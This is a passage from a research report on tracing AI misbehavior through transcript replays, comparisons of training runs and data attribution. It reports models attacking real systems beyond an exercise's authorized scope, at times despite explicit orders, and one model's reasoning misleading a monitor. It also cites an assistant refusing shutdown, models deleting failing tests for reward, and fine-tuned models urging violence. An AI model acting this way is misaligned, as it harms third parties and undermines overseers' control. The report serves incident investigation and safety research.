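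The researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reasoning for it. The model stopped in every replay when they wrote that the situation was real, and in none when they wrote that the internet was simulated.

The researchers also tested whether the model had kept going because it lacked an acceptable way to quit. They changed its instructions to say that it could end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason, such as a failure in the environment. In replays from the point where the target disappeared, the model then gave up within four turns every time. In replays from a later point, when it was already debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time. The lack of an acceptable way to quit was therefore a but-for cause of the later attacks, and providing one worked much better before the model had begun to look elsewhere.

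Claude Opus 4.7, the model in the third incident, attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to that of its fictional target. It recognized in its reasoning that the company was real and assumed that it was part of the exercise. Anthropic replayed this transcript with three different additions and recorded how far the model went:

| Addition to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Altered data, tried to bypass a login, or scanned | Neither |
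|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 31.3% |
| A registration record showing a years-old business | 50.0% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| A banner on the company's system forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% | 77.1% |
| A note in the user's turn forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The registration record gave Opus 4.7 more evidence of something it already accepted, and its behavior barely changed. The banner and the note contradicted its assumption that it had permission, and both sharply reduced the attacks. The transcript alone could not have shown this, because the model almost never mentioned permission in the incident or the replays.

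### UK AISI's edited summaries

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so software for long tasks periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary, a step called compaction. Järviniemi and colleagues made their edits in such a summary, which is short enough to keep consistent. If an investigator instead changes one output in a transcript of hundreds of actions, other parts of the transcript may contradict the change.

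Researchers summarized the transcript of UK AISI's incident up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit malicious code to the software project. The summary called real people "personas" and described parts of the environment as simulated, so the researchers first replaced this wording with neutral terms. They then prepared 16 clarifying edits. Some removed details that Mythos 5 had cited as signs that the project's maintainer was staged. Others stated that the model was on the live internet, that the maintainer was outside the authorized targets, that an attack would affect real people, or that an attack would not help the model retrieve the secret data it had to find.

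The team ran 25 replays of up to 50 turns for each even number of clarifications from 0 to 16, choosing the clarifications at random. The replies to the model's commands came from Petri, a testing tool in which one model simulates the environment for another. Claude Opus 5 simulated the environment and graded the results. In a separate branch, the team stopped the task and asked Mythos 5 directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

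With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 stated more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its attack rate did not fall. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 replays, though that count includes replays in which it only prepared a further attack. If the true rate were below about 89%, a result of 25 out of 25 would occur less than 5% of the time. The word "personas" had been removed from the summary even in the replays with no clarifications, so the attack did not depend on the model seeing that label there.

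The researchers then added a section to the summary to tell the model that the accounts were real and out of scope and that it should not attack them. Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 replays. With so few samples, the underlying rate could be from about 3% to 31%. Järviniemi and colleagues find it concerning that the model did not always comply, but they note that scope instructions would more often appear in the system prompt or the user's message.

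The order stopped the attack in 22 replays, while the 16 clarifications never did. Its position may have mattered as well as its wording. The order had its own heading at the end of the summary, while the clarifications were scattered through it, and the reminder experiment suggests that Mythos 5 was influenced more by what it had read last. Position might also explain why Anthropic's single line about a live host blocked the original route, when a similar statement among the 16 clarifications did not. However, the two attacks also differed in other ways, and neither team reports trying both edits on the same transcript.

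An explicit limit on scope has also affected the behavior of a model other than Mythos 5. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, tested an OpenAI model in simulated exercises modeled on recent incidents. Their standard instructions listed the networks in scope. When they added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. These runs used the ten scenarios in which GPT-6 Astra had misbehaved most in early testing. Across the full set of scenarios, without the added sentence, it attempted to deliver malicious code in 29% of runs.

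### From a rate to a single event

Replays measure how often an incident recurs, and these rates can put a lower limit on the probability that a change would have prevented one particular incident. Suppose that, as in the GPT-6 Astra figures, about 52 of 100 runs without the added sentence contain an attack. Had the same runs included the sentence, about 8 would contain one, so at most about 8 of the 52 attacks would have happened anyway. The probability that the sentence would have prevented any particular one of the 52, called the probability of necessity, is therefore at least 44/52, or about 85%.

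When an edit leaves the rate unchanged, the same reasoning can't show whether the edit affected a single case. With realistic evidence, Mythos 5's attack rate at action 67 stayed at about 45%. The evidence may have made no difference to any replay, or it may have prevented some attacks and caused an equal number of others, which would leave the rate the same.

Sometimes the recorded event was unusual. The research model stopped in the incident, but it did so in only about one replay in 18. Anthropic does not know how long it would otherwise have continued. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would more likely than not have stopped within 130 actions, but if the same influences governed all its decisions, it might have continued indefinitely.

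### What can distort a replay

Everything before the cut stays in the input, including the model's earlier misconduct. Anthropic warns that some misbehavior in its replays may be the model continuing what it had already begun. UK AISI's edited summaries still recorded a fake account that Mythos 5 had created and a ranked plan for continuing the attack. Replays from such a late point can show what makes a model continue an attack, but they provide little evidence about what made it start.

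It helps to start the replay from an earlier point, as Anthropic did at action 58. Investigators can also rebuild the whole situation and run the model from the beginning, which removes the inherited misconduct. In Anthropic's simulated reconstruction of a misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. However, the model running the simulation was trying to provoke misbehavior, so the rate is probably higher than a fixed environment would produce.

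The invented replies can also reveal to the model that it is in a replay. This is a particular problem when the experiment tests whether the model treats its surroundings as real, because any edit stating that they are real is false during the replay. In 9% of UK AISI's replays of the incident, Mythos 5 considered the possibility that the replies it received were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident because it recognized simulations too often. In their larger set of simulated exercises, it stated in 89% of runs that replies were fabricated. Souly and colleagues describe a case in which it miscounted a 64-character string as having 63 characters and took this as a sign that the string was fake.

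A model's suspicion that a replay is staged can bias the results in either direction. It may attack more readily if it believes its targets are fake, or hold back if it believes researchers are testing its conduct. Single-step replays avoid invented replies, but they show only the model's next action.

Edits can be unnatural. Real servers do not normally display a message saying they are not replicas, so the replays with Anthropic's unambiguous line show how Mythos 5 reacts to a statement it would rarely see. An edit may also have an effect just by interrupting the model. When Anthropic started the research model's reasoning with a neutral sentence that took no side on whether the internet was real, the model stopped in 14% of replays, compared with 5.5% with no edit. The difference may be due to chance, but it shows why replays need a control edit with no relevant content.

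The model may write a deleted thought again a few lines later, so a single deletion can appear to have no effect even if the thought was important. *Thought Branches* (2025), a paper on interpreting models' reasoning, presents a method of repeated resampling that measures how resilient particular sentences are to deletion.

The graders are another source of error, since both teams used language models to classify far more text than people could check. The measured rate also depends on what the researchers count. In its evidence experiment, Anthropic found actions outside the test environment at a rate of about 45% when replaying from action 67. In a different experiment starting from the same action, it judged that Mythos 5 proceeded in about 77% of single-turn replays. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates, since a grader that is too strict or too lenient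 should affect both conditions.

That reasoning fails if the edit influences the grader as well as the model. A grader that reads "this is a live host" may judge the same command more harshly than one that doesn't. The risk is real, because Mythos 5's talk of a simulation had led Anthropic's own monitor to let most of the attack pass. Graders would be less exposed to this risk if they saw only the model's commands, without the edited text or the model's reasoning.

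### What a replay leaves unchanged

Replays can show which information changed a model's behavior, and by how much, but not where the underlying disposition came from. For example, the reminder stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was fresh and 40% when it was three turns old. RL that rewarded persistence could have produced this pattern, as could pretraining on text in which people seldom abandon a plan halfway, or a general weakness in following older instructions. A thousand more replays of the same transcript would measure the two percentages more precisely, but wouldn't help distinguish between these explanations.

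Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favored models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusions let them complete their tasks, though they describe their evidence as relatively indirect. Testing the idea would require running the same replays on a second model that was trained differently.

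## Whether a different training run would have behaved the same way

Two training runs with the same data, code and settings produce different weights and sometimes different behavior. A single comparison between a model and one that was trained differently therefore can't separate the effect of the change in training from the effect of chance.

### How two runs come to differ

A training program gives the network random starting weights and shuffles the training data. Both steps use a random number generator, and a number called the seed determines its output. Engineers who reuse a seed with the same software normally get the same starting weights and data order.

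Two training runs with the same seed can still produce different weights. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most training, split long sums into thousands of parts, and different hardware combines the parts in different orders. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains that, for this reason, even someone who follows a published training recipe exactly ends up with slightly different weights.

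RL adds another source of variation because the model generates its own training examples by random sampling. If a coding model happens to delete a failing test early in one run and gets a high score, the update makes it more likely to do so again. In another run, this may happen much later or never.

Small differences can grow because each update depends on the current weights. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured this by copying a small image classifier during training, altering the copy slightly, and training both identically with all other randomness removed. They then blended the two sets of final weights in various proportions. If the blends performed worse than either network, the two had reached different solutions. Altering a single weight at the start was enough to cause this. The same alterations had much less effect after only 0.5% of training,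 and by the halfway point only very large ones had any. The gap between the two networks did not grow exponentially, whereas in a textbook chaotic system it would. Pretrained networks were far more stable during fine-tuning, although longer pretraining made some language models less stable.

### What to hold fixed when removing a document

The claim "Had this document been absent, the model would not have done this" has no definite truth value until someone says what else stays the same.

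To test how OPEN-1B, the model that Donaghy and colleagues trained, would have behaved without a particular document, an experimenter has to specify how the document is removed. The training program picks documents in a random order, joins them end to end and cuts the resulting text into windows of 4,097 tokens. Removing a 500-token document would shift every later cut by 500 tokens. It would also change the order of the documents, because the same random seed generally orders 9,999 documents differently from 10,000. The experimenter could avoid both effects by filling the gap with blank text or another document, or could start again with a new seed. All these methods remove the document, but they produce different training runs and possibly different models.

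If the experimenter fixes everything, down to the rounding, the claim is definitely true or false, but which it is may have little to do with the document's content. Suppose 60% of runs on some dataset produce a model that misbehaves, and the dataset contains an irrelevant cake recipe. Suppose also that deleting the recipe disturbs training as thoroughly as changing the seed would. If the experimenter repeats a misbehaving run without the recipe, the new model has a 40% chance of behaving well, in which case the recipe passes the but-for test. If a million irrelevant documents were tested this way, about 400,000 would count as causes.

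The claim is more useful if the random choices can vary between runs. It then means that runs misbehave less often without the document than with it. This is false for the cake recipe, because 60% of runs misbehave with or without it.

### Underspecification

Models from different training runs can behave differently yet do equally well on the developer's tests. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard explanation. It calls a training process underspecified when the process could return many models that perform equally well on new data of the kind used in training but behave differently on other kinds of data. Nothing in the process favors one of these models over another, so arbitrary details such as the random seed determine which one it returns.

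They illustrate the idea with a simple epidemic model. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is the rate of transmission and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only that difference. A β of 0.35 with a *D* of 10 gives a growth rate of 0.25 a day, and so does a β of 0.5 with a *D* of 4. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but about 36% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and about 15% with the second.

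D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 neural-network image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. The classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy on the standard test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A classifier's score on the standard test was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated images.

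Researchers pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 resulting models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but they relied on gender stereotypes to very different degrees. The correlation between a model's gender associations for various occupations and the real share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Models with the same pretraining tended to resemble one another, so some of the variation came from the random seed used in pretraining.

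D'Amour and colleagues treat failures with a structural origin separately. For example, a skin-lesion classifier learned to rely on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks help predict cancer in the training data, so any model that fits those data as well as possible will use them. An investigator can tell the two kinds of failure apart by retraining. If every run misbehaves, the cause is probably something all the runs share, such as the data or the reward. If only some do, the training process allowed the misbehavior but didn't require it. There may then be no bad document to find, and the developer may do better to add training examples or tests that rule the behavior out.

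### How much safety behavior varies

Chance in pretraining can also affect whether a language model refuses harmful requests. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, started with 75 models, three pretrained on each of 25 datasets. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, which produced 150 models with a billion weights each. They tested these models on 3,212 prompts designed to get around safety training and recorded how often each prompt succeeded on each model. A correlation of 1 between two models would mean that the prompts' success rates on them rose and fell together perfectly.

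| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data and seed, but separate runs | 0.844 |
| The same data only | 0.811 |
| Neither data nor run | 0.779 |

The figure for separate runs with the same seed comes from one dataset, and the others are averages over all 25 datasets. Models trained with the same seed were hardly more alike than models trained with different seeds, so which prompts worked depended mainly on the particular run. Changing the data as well as the seed made little further difference.

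The data mattered more for how often a model failed overall. Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation in that rate to the dataset, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the order of the safety training, though with wide margins of error. The dataset may therefore explain why models trained on it fail so often, even if it doesn't explain why a particular model failed on a particular prompt. Even for overall rates, one model per dataset is a poor guide. Comparisons of two datasets using one model for each ranked them in the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the average of six models per dataset.

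Fine-tuning adds its own variation. The most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) was a small Llama model whose harmfulness score was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the random seed, with the same fine-tuning data and settings.

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects too, which is called emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds each and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Two models became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and three with only one. Llama-3.1-70B, for instance, scored 2.06 points worse than its secure-code counterpart on a ten-point scale with one seed and 0.99 points worse with the other, and only the larger gap was statistically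 significant.

The misalignment may also have been present in the other run, because a real gap can miss the threshold for significance. All three models shifted toward misalignment with both seeds. Two seeds can show that the size of the effect varies, but they provide little evidence of how often it appears.

Some other results suggest that training runs behave similarly. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) varied the learning schedule of a narrow fine-tuning and found no strong example of a run that fitted the training data as well as the others but stayed better aligned. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares ten seeds at each of five model sizes and reports that language modeling is largely stable, with some exceptions. The PolyPythias result is compatible with underspecification, because runs can closely agree on what training measures and still differ in other behavior. The PolyPythias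 models also weren't trained to refuse requests, so the stability may not extend to refusal.

### Comparing sets of runs

The remedy is to train many models with a suspect data source and many without it, each from a fresh seed, and compare how many in each group misbehave. The sample size is the number of runs, not the number of prompts, because testing one model on a thousand more prompts measures that model better but gives no information about how models from other runs would have turned out.

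Counting runs also works better than averaging their scores when the runs fall into distinct groups. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models trained to add numbers and then tested on longer sums than they had seen. At many model sizes, some seeds produced models that did well and others produced models that did badly, with few in between, so the average described almost none of them.

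Suppose 12 of 20 runs with the data source misbehave, and 6 of 20 without it. The source appears to double the rate. But an investigator whose model had the source and misbehaved wants to know how likely that particular model would have been to behave well without it. This is the probability of necessity (PN) again, applied to a change in training instead of a change in the model's input.

Let *p*₁ be the rate of misbehavior with the source and *p*₀ the rate without it. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, proved that

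(*p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(*p*₁, 1 − *p*₀)/*p*₁,

where the lower bound is zero if *p*₀ is larger than *p*₁. In the example *p*₁ is 0.6 and *p*₀ is 0.3. The lower bound is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5, and the upper bound is 0.6/0.6, or 1.

An example with 100 different sets of random choices, each used once with the source and once without, shows why the rates only narrow PN to a range. With the source, 60 of the sets lead to misbehavior, and without it 30 do. If the 30 are all among the 60, half of the 60 would have led to misbehavior anyway, and PN is 0.5. If the 30 are instead all among the 40 that led to good behavior with the source, each of the 60 led to misbehavior only because of the source, so PN is 1, but the source also prevented misbehavior in 30 other cases. Both possibilities produce the same rates, so no number of separate runs can distinguish them.

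If the source never prevents misbehavior, a condition Tian and Pearl call monotonicity, PN equals the lower bound exactly. This condition is often reasonable for a poison but doubtful for training data in general, since removing almost any of it can either cause or prevent misbehavior. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that partial knowledge of the causal structure can also narrow the range. Sometimes the rates alone are enough to judge whether the model would probably have misbehaved without the source. If 90% of runs misbehave with the source and 60% without it, PN must be between 0.33 and 0.44, so the model would more likely than not have misbehaved anyway.

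The formula also requires that the two groups not differ systematically in any other way. Assigning the data source at random meets this condition, but comparing a company's successive models does not.

Twenty runs in each group leave a lot of uncertainty about the rates. With 12 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%, and with 6 of 20, from 15% to 52% (95% confidence intervals). If the source had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 11% of the time. The lower bound on PN, estimated at 0.5, could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.77, so reporting only that PN is "between 0.5 and 1" would leave out the larger part of the uncertainty. With 100 runs in each group and the same proportions, the lower bound would lie between about 0.30 and 0.64.

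### When a developer trains a model only once

Nobody trains a frontier model 20 times, let alone 200, to see how else it might have turned out. Even research models can be too expensive to train repeatedly. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a set of models for studying training, says its developers trained each model once because 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million. One could therefore object that the probability of necessity for a frontier model depends on two rates that nobody will ever observe. Three common methods estimate these rates at lower cost, and each depends on an assumption.

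Researchers can train small models many times, but to apply the results to large models they have to assume that small ones vary, and respond to the data, in the same way. Chang and colleagues found that the particular run mattered at 150 million, 300 million and a billion weights, but frontier models are far larger. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that larger models with different seeds slowly became more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never did. Small models may therefore exaggerate the role of chance. They may also lack the behavior being studied. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion weights, so someone who had studied only smaller ones might have concluded that there was little to explain.

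Researchers can start several runs from the same checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, to avoid repeating the training before it. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) forked a billion-weight model into six branches and trained each on 500 million tokens from a different source. All six then had identical fine-tuning, after which they behaved almost identically in tests. But after the same further training, based on preferences between pairs of answers, the refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the branch trained on ordinary web text and by 24.0 points in the branch trained on text about safety, averaged over three seeds.

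Forking assumes that the cause acted after the checkpoint, which is easy to get wrong. In Lu and colleagues' study, an investigator who forked from the last checkpoint that looked normal in tests would have started after the data that made the difference. Forks also inherit the effects of earlier randomness. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, models from one pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts, so an investigator who forked only after pretraining would see little of the variation between full runs. This may be acceptable for a behavior that arose in RL, because the question is then what RL did to that particular pretrained model.

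**Fixed randomness.** A developer can also remove the randomness by forcing the hardware to add numbers in a set order. Donaghy and colleagues did this for all of OPEN-1B's pretraining, so anyone can repeat any step on different hardware and get exactly the same bits. Their training ran about five times slower than an optimized version. The slowdown may be smaller for larger developers, since *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports deterministic calculations throughout training with minimal overhead.

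Controlled reruns work well when a fault appears early and reliably. An early version of OPEN-1B became unstable after about 2,000 steps. The team replaced the suspected components one at a time and traced the fault to the one that rounds weights to 8-bit integers. Each test needed only a short run, whereas learned misbehavior may not appear until training is almost complete.

An investigator can test a training document's effect by removing it and repeating the run with the same random choices, but this assumes that such a run is the relevant comparison. It isn't clear that keeping those choices preserves much of a model's behavior once the data change. Chang and colleagues trained some models that shared only their starting weights and others that shared only their data order, although the hardware still added noise. The models' patterns of failure correlated at 0.822 in both cases, compared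 with 0.823 for models that shared neither. An exact rerun with one document removed is therefore still a single run, and estimating how often the behavior would have appeared without that document takes many runs with different random choices.

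## Tracing a behavior back to training data

Comparing sets of training runs can show whether a data source contributed to misbehavior, but someone has to suspect that source first. Training data attribution starts from the behavior and estimates how much each training example contributed to it. It could narrow millions of documents to a few worth testing.

### Retraining without an example

The most direct way to measure an example's contribution is leave-one-out retraining. An experimenter trains one model on the whole dataset *D* and another on everything except the example *z*, then compares them. Let *m* be a measurement of the behavior, such as the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, give the standard definition:

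influence of *z* = *m*(model trained on *D*) − *m*(model trained on *D* without *z*)

A positive influence means that the example made the behavior more likely. The definition also works when *z* is a group of examples.

Measuring the influence of each document in a set of a million takes a million retrainings. Some documents may matter only in combination, and there are about 500 billion pairs to try. One document's effect is also likely to be much smaller than the variation between random seeds, so each retraining would have to be repeated many times.

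Tracing a behavior back to training data requires training records that outside investigators usually lack, as UK AISI found with Mythos 5. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) treats training data attribution as a method for investigators who have both the weights and the training data, typically the model's owner.

### The influence function

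An influence function estimates, without retraining, how removing an example from the training data would change a model. It calculates how the trained model would change if the example counted very slightly less in training, then extrapolates to removing it completely. Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them to machine learning in 2017.

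Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, write the influence of a training example *z* on a measured behavior *f* as

*I*(*z*) = −∇*f*(θ\*)ᵀ **H**⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ\*)

where θ\* stands for the trained weights. The other terms, from right to left, are:

- ∇*L*(*z*, θ\*) is the gradient of the model's error on *z*. For each weight, it gives the rate at which that error would rise if the weight increased.
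- **H**, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that records how sharply the average training error curves in every direction. Its inverse, **H**⁻¹, converts a push on the weights into the distance they would move, which is long where the error is nearly flat and short where it is steep.
- ∇*f*(θ\*) gives the rate at which the behavior changes with each weight.

The minus sign appears because training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the error. In a dataset of *N* examples, each counts for 1/*N* of the average, so the predicted effect of removing *z* is −*I*(*z*)/*N*.

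For example, suppose a model with a single weight learns the average of 1, 2, 3 and 6 by minimizing half the squared distance to each number. Its trained weight is 3. At that weight, the error on the 6 has a slope of −3 and the curvature is 1, so the influence of the 6 on the weight is 3. The formula predicts that removing the 6 would lower the weight by 3/4, to 2.25. The weight would actually fall by 1, to 2, the average of the remaining numbers. The prediction falls short because it extrapolates in a straight line from a tiny change in how much the 6 counts. With a thousand numbers, it would fall short by only 0.1% of the actual change.

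The formula assumes that exactly one set of weights has the lowest training error and that training found it. A deep network usually has many equally good sets, and developers often stop training before it reaches any of them. The Hessian may then have no inverse. Researchers replace it with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, an approximation with no negative eigenvalues, and add a small positive constant to the diagonal. This addition, called damping, guarantees that an inverse exists.

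Size is another obstacle, because the Hessian of a model with a billion weights has 10¹⁸ entries. Koh and Liang used algorithms that approximate the product of **H**⁻¹ and a gradient without writing out the matrix. Grosse and colleagues used a faster approximation called EK-FAC, which ignores interactions between layers and describes the curvature within each layer using much smaller matrices.

### What the formula estimates in a deep network

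Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, compared the predictions of influence functions with the results of retraining. They trained each of several models on a full dataset and then 20 more times, leaving out a different random example each time. The predictions were accurate for logistic regression, a simple statistical model, but for five neural networks that classified handwritten digits, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in test error ranged from −0.08 to 0.12, too weak to be useful.

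Bae and colleagues found that most of this mismatch arose because the formula describes a different experiment, and that little came from errors in the calculation, such as extrapolating in a straight line. Leave-one-out retraining starts from scratch, but the formula describes a small adjustment to a model that has already finished training. Damping keeps the adjusted weights close to the original ones. Also, if the developer stopped training early, further training would change the model in ways unrelated to the missing example, and the formula leaves those changes out.

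Influence functions actually estimate a quantity called the proximal Bregman response function. An experimenter can compute it directly by training the finished model to do worse on *z* while penalizing any change in its other predictions or its weights. For the same five networks, its rank correlation with the influence estimates was between 0.52 and 0.99.

Bae and colleagues argue that influence scores are good enough for many uses, such as finding mislabeled examples. The scores are less helpful for finding a root cause, because a high score shows only that the finished model is sensitive to a training document, not whether a model trained without that document would have misbehaved.

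### Influence in large language models

Grosse and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion weights. In one test case, a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant refuses, saying it would "prefer to continue existing and learning". For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential training passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with this reply but were about unrelated subjects, including the history of the Anglican church in America. For the largest model, the most influential passage came from a novel in which a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew to stay. Another influential passage described a man close to death in a desert.

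Grosse and colleagues conclude from this and similar cases that such replies probably come from imitating similar behavior in the training data, not from sophisticated planning. Retraining would have taken too much compute, so they checked their estimates against the proximal Bregman response function instead. They therefore did not show that the reply would disappear without these passages. They also searched only a fraction of the pretraining data, and their models had not been fine-tuned.

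Grosse and colleagues found that influence on a model's replies was spread over many training passages. In a model with 22 billion weights, the most influential 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the reply. If a passage has an influence of 1, adding another copy of it to the training data would multiply the probability of the reply by about 2.7. None of the eight replies they plotted for the largest model had a passage that influential, and influences above 0.1, which would raise the probability by about 10%, were rare. They concluded that the model had learned these replies from many examples together.

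### Scoring predictions against real retraining

Researchers have also built attribution methods from the results of retraining. Datamodels, introduced in 2022, require training many models on random subsets of the data, then fitting a linear equation to the results, with one coefficient for each training example. This takes too many training runs for a large model. TRAK, introduced in 2023 by some of the same researchers, instead uses compressed gradients from a few trained models.

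The usual measure of accuracy is the linear datamodeling score. A researcher removes a random portion of the training data, often 1%, retrains the model, and records how its error on a test question changed. After repeating this with many random portions, the researcher calculates the rank correlation between the actual changes and those the attribution method predicted. A score of 1 means the method ranked the portions perfectly, and a score near 0 means it did no better than chance.

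The method in *MAGIC* came close to a perfect score. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out that earlier methods predict the average behavior of models trained on a changed dataset, but not the random variation between those models. They instead fix the starting weights, the data order and every other random choice, so that the weight given to each example determines the model's final behavior. MAGIC computes the exact derivative of that behavior with respect to the example weights by working backward through every training update. It needs no Hessian inverse and does not assume that training reached a minimum.

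Tracing each behavior this way takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation needed by tracing weighted mixtures of behaviors and estimating the individual influences from the results. They tested this on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million weights.

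Training from scratch has proved harder to trace. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. The training data included problems that require multiplying and then adding, but none that require adding and then multiplying, and the test was 200 problems of the missing kind. When they applied MAGIC to an entire run of 30,518 updates, the derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step backward, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰ over the whole run, and 44.7% of the scores became too large for the computer to represent. Capping the derivative made the scores finite, but they barely predicted the results of retraining. MAGIC worked much better when they traced only 100 updates from a saved checkpoint.

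| Test | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (Ilyas and Engstrom) | Best earlier method | 0.25 |
| Image classifier (Ilyas and Engstrom) | MAGIC | 0.96 |
| Fine-tuning a 2-billion-weight language model (Ilyas and Engstrom) | Earlier methods | No better than chance |
| Fine-tuning a 2-billion-weight language model (Ilyas and Engstrom) | MAGIC | 0.97 |
| Full training of an 86-million-weight language model (Lee and colleagues) | MAGIC with capped derivative | 0.17–0.22 |
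| 100 updates of a 152-million-weight language model (Lee and colleagues) | MAGIC | 0.86–0.99 |

These scores measure how well a method predicts the model's error on test questions after someone removes training data at random. The studies did not test whether a method can predict what an investigator would want to know, which is whether a model attacks a server or deceives a user after someone removes data that looks suspicious.

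### Other runs, later data and whole stages

MAGIC is also accurate only for one set of random choices. When Lee and colleagues compared the influence of the same blocks of training text in runs with different seeds or settings, the rankings had a correlation of at most 0.09. A document that ranks near the top in the run that produced a misbehaving model may therefore be unimportant in the next run on the same data, and removing it might not prevent the behavior from returning.

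Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose estimating how a training example affects the whole distribution of models that training could produce. In a small demonstration, they trained networks to fit a curve to a set of points. Removing one point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing its neighbor shifted the average only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run. A dataset could likewise make a few runs misbehave much more without changing the average rate of misbehavior, and a method that measures only averages would not detect this effect.

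In RL, removing one of a model's early attempts from training also changes its later attempts. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) argues that these changes are part of the early attempt's influence. An investigator who deletes one attempt from the log and keeps all the others would miss that part. This would matter for Mythos 5, since Anthropic searched the model's RL data for the origin of its biased reasoning.

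A developer may want to know only which stage of training caused a behavior. In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) define a stage's effect as the difference between the finished model's behavior and the behavior it would have had if that stage's updates had been skipped and all the other stages had gone ahead. To estimate this without retraining, they calculate how much each of the stage's updates changed the weights, follow that change through the later updates, and add up the results. In tests, the method identified stages in which image classifiers and toxic-text detectors had learned misleading correlations.

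A language model without pretraining could hardly write a sentence, so by this definition pretraining is partly responsible for nearly everything the model does. To find out whether something was wrong with the pretraining, a developer would have to compare the model with one pretrained differently.

### Emergent misalignment

Experimenters can avoid these estimation problems by choosing the suspect data themselves and training with and without it. Their results show that an effect can be hard to explain even when its source is certain.

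*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment the researchers first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant's answer contained a security vulnerability and didn't mention it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it told a user who was fed up with her husband to consider hiring a hitman, and it claimed that AI should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's.

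The researchers trained several other models for comparison. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the effect. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned either. In the most informative comparison, the training data contained the same insecure code, but the users had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. These models also did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the assistant's apparent intent in the training data matters, not just the code it writes.

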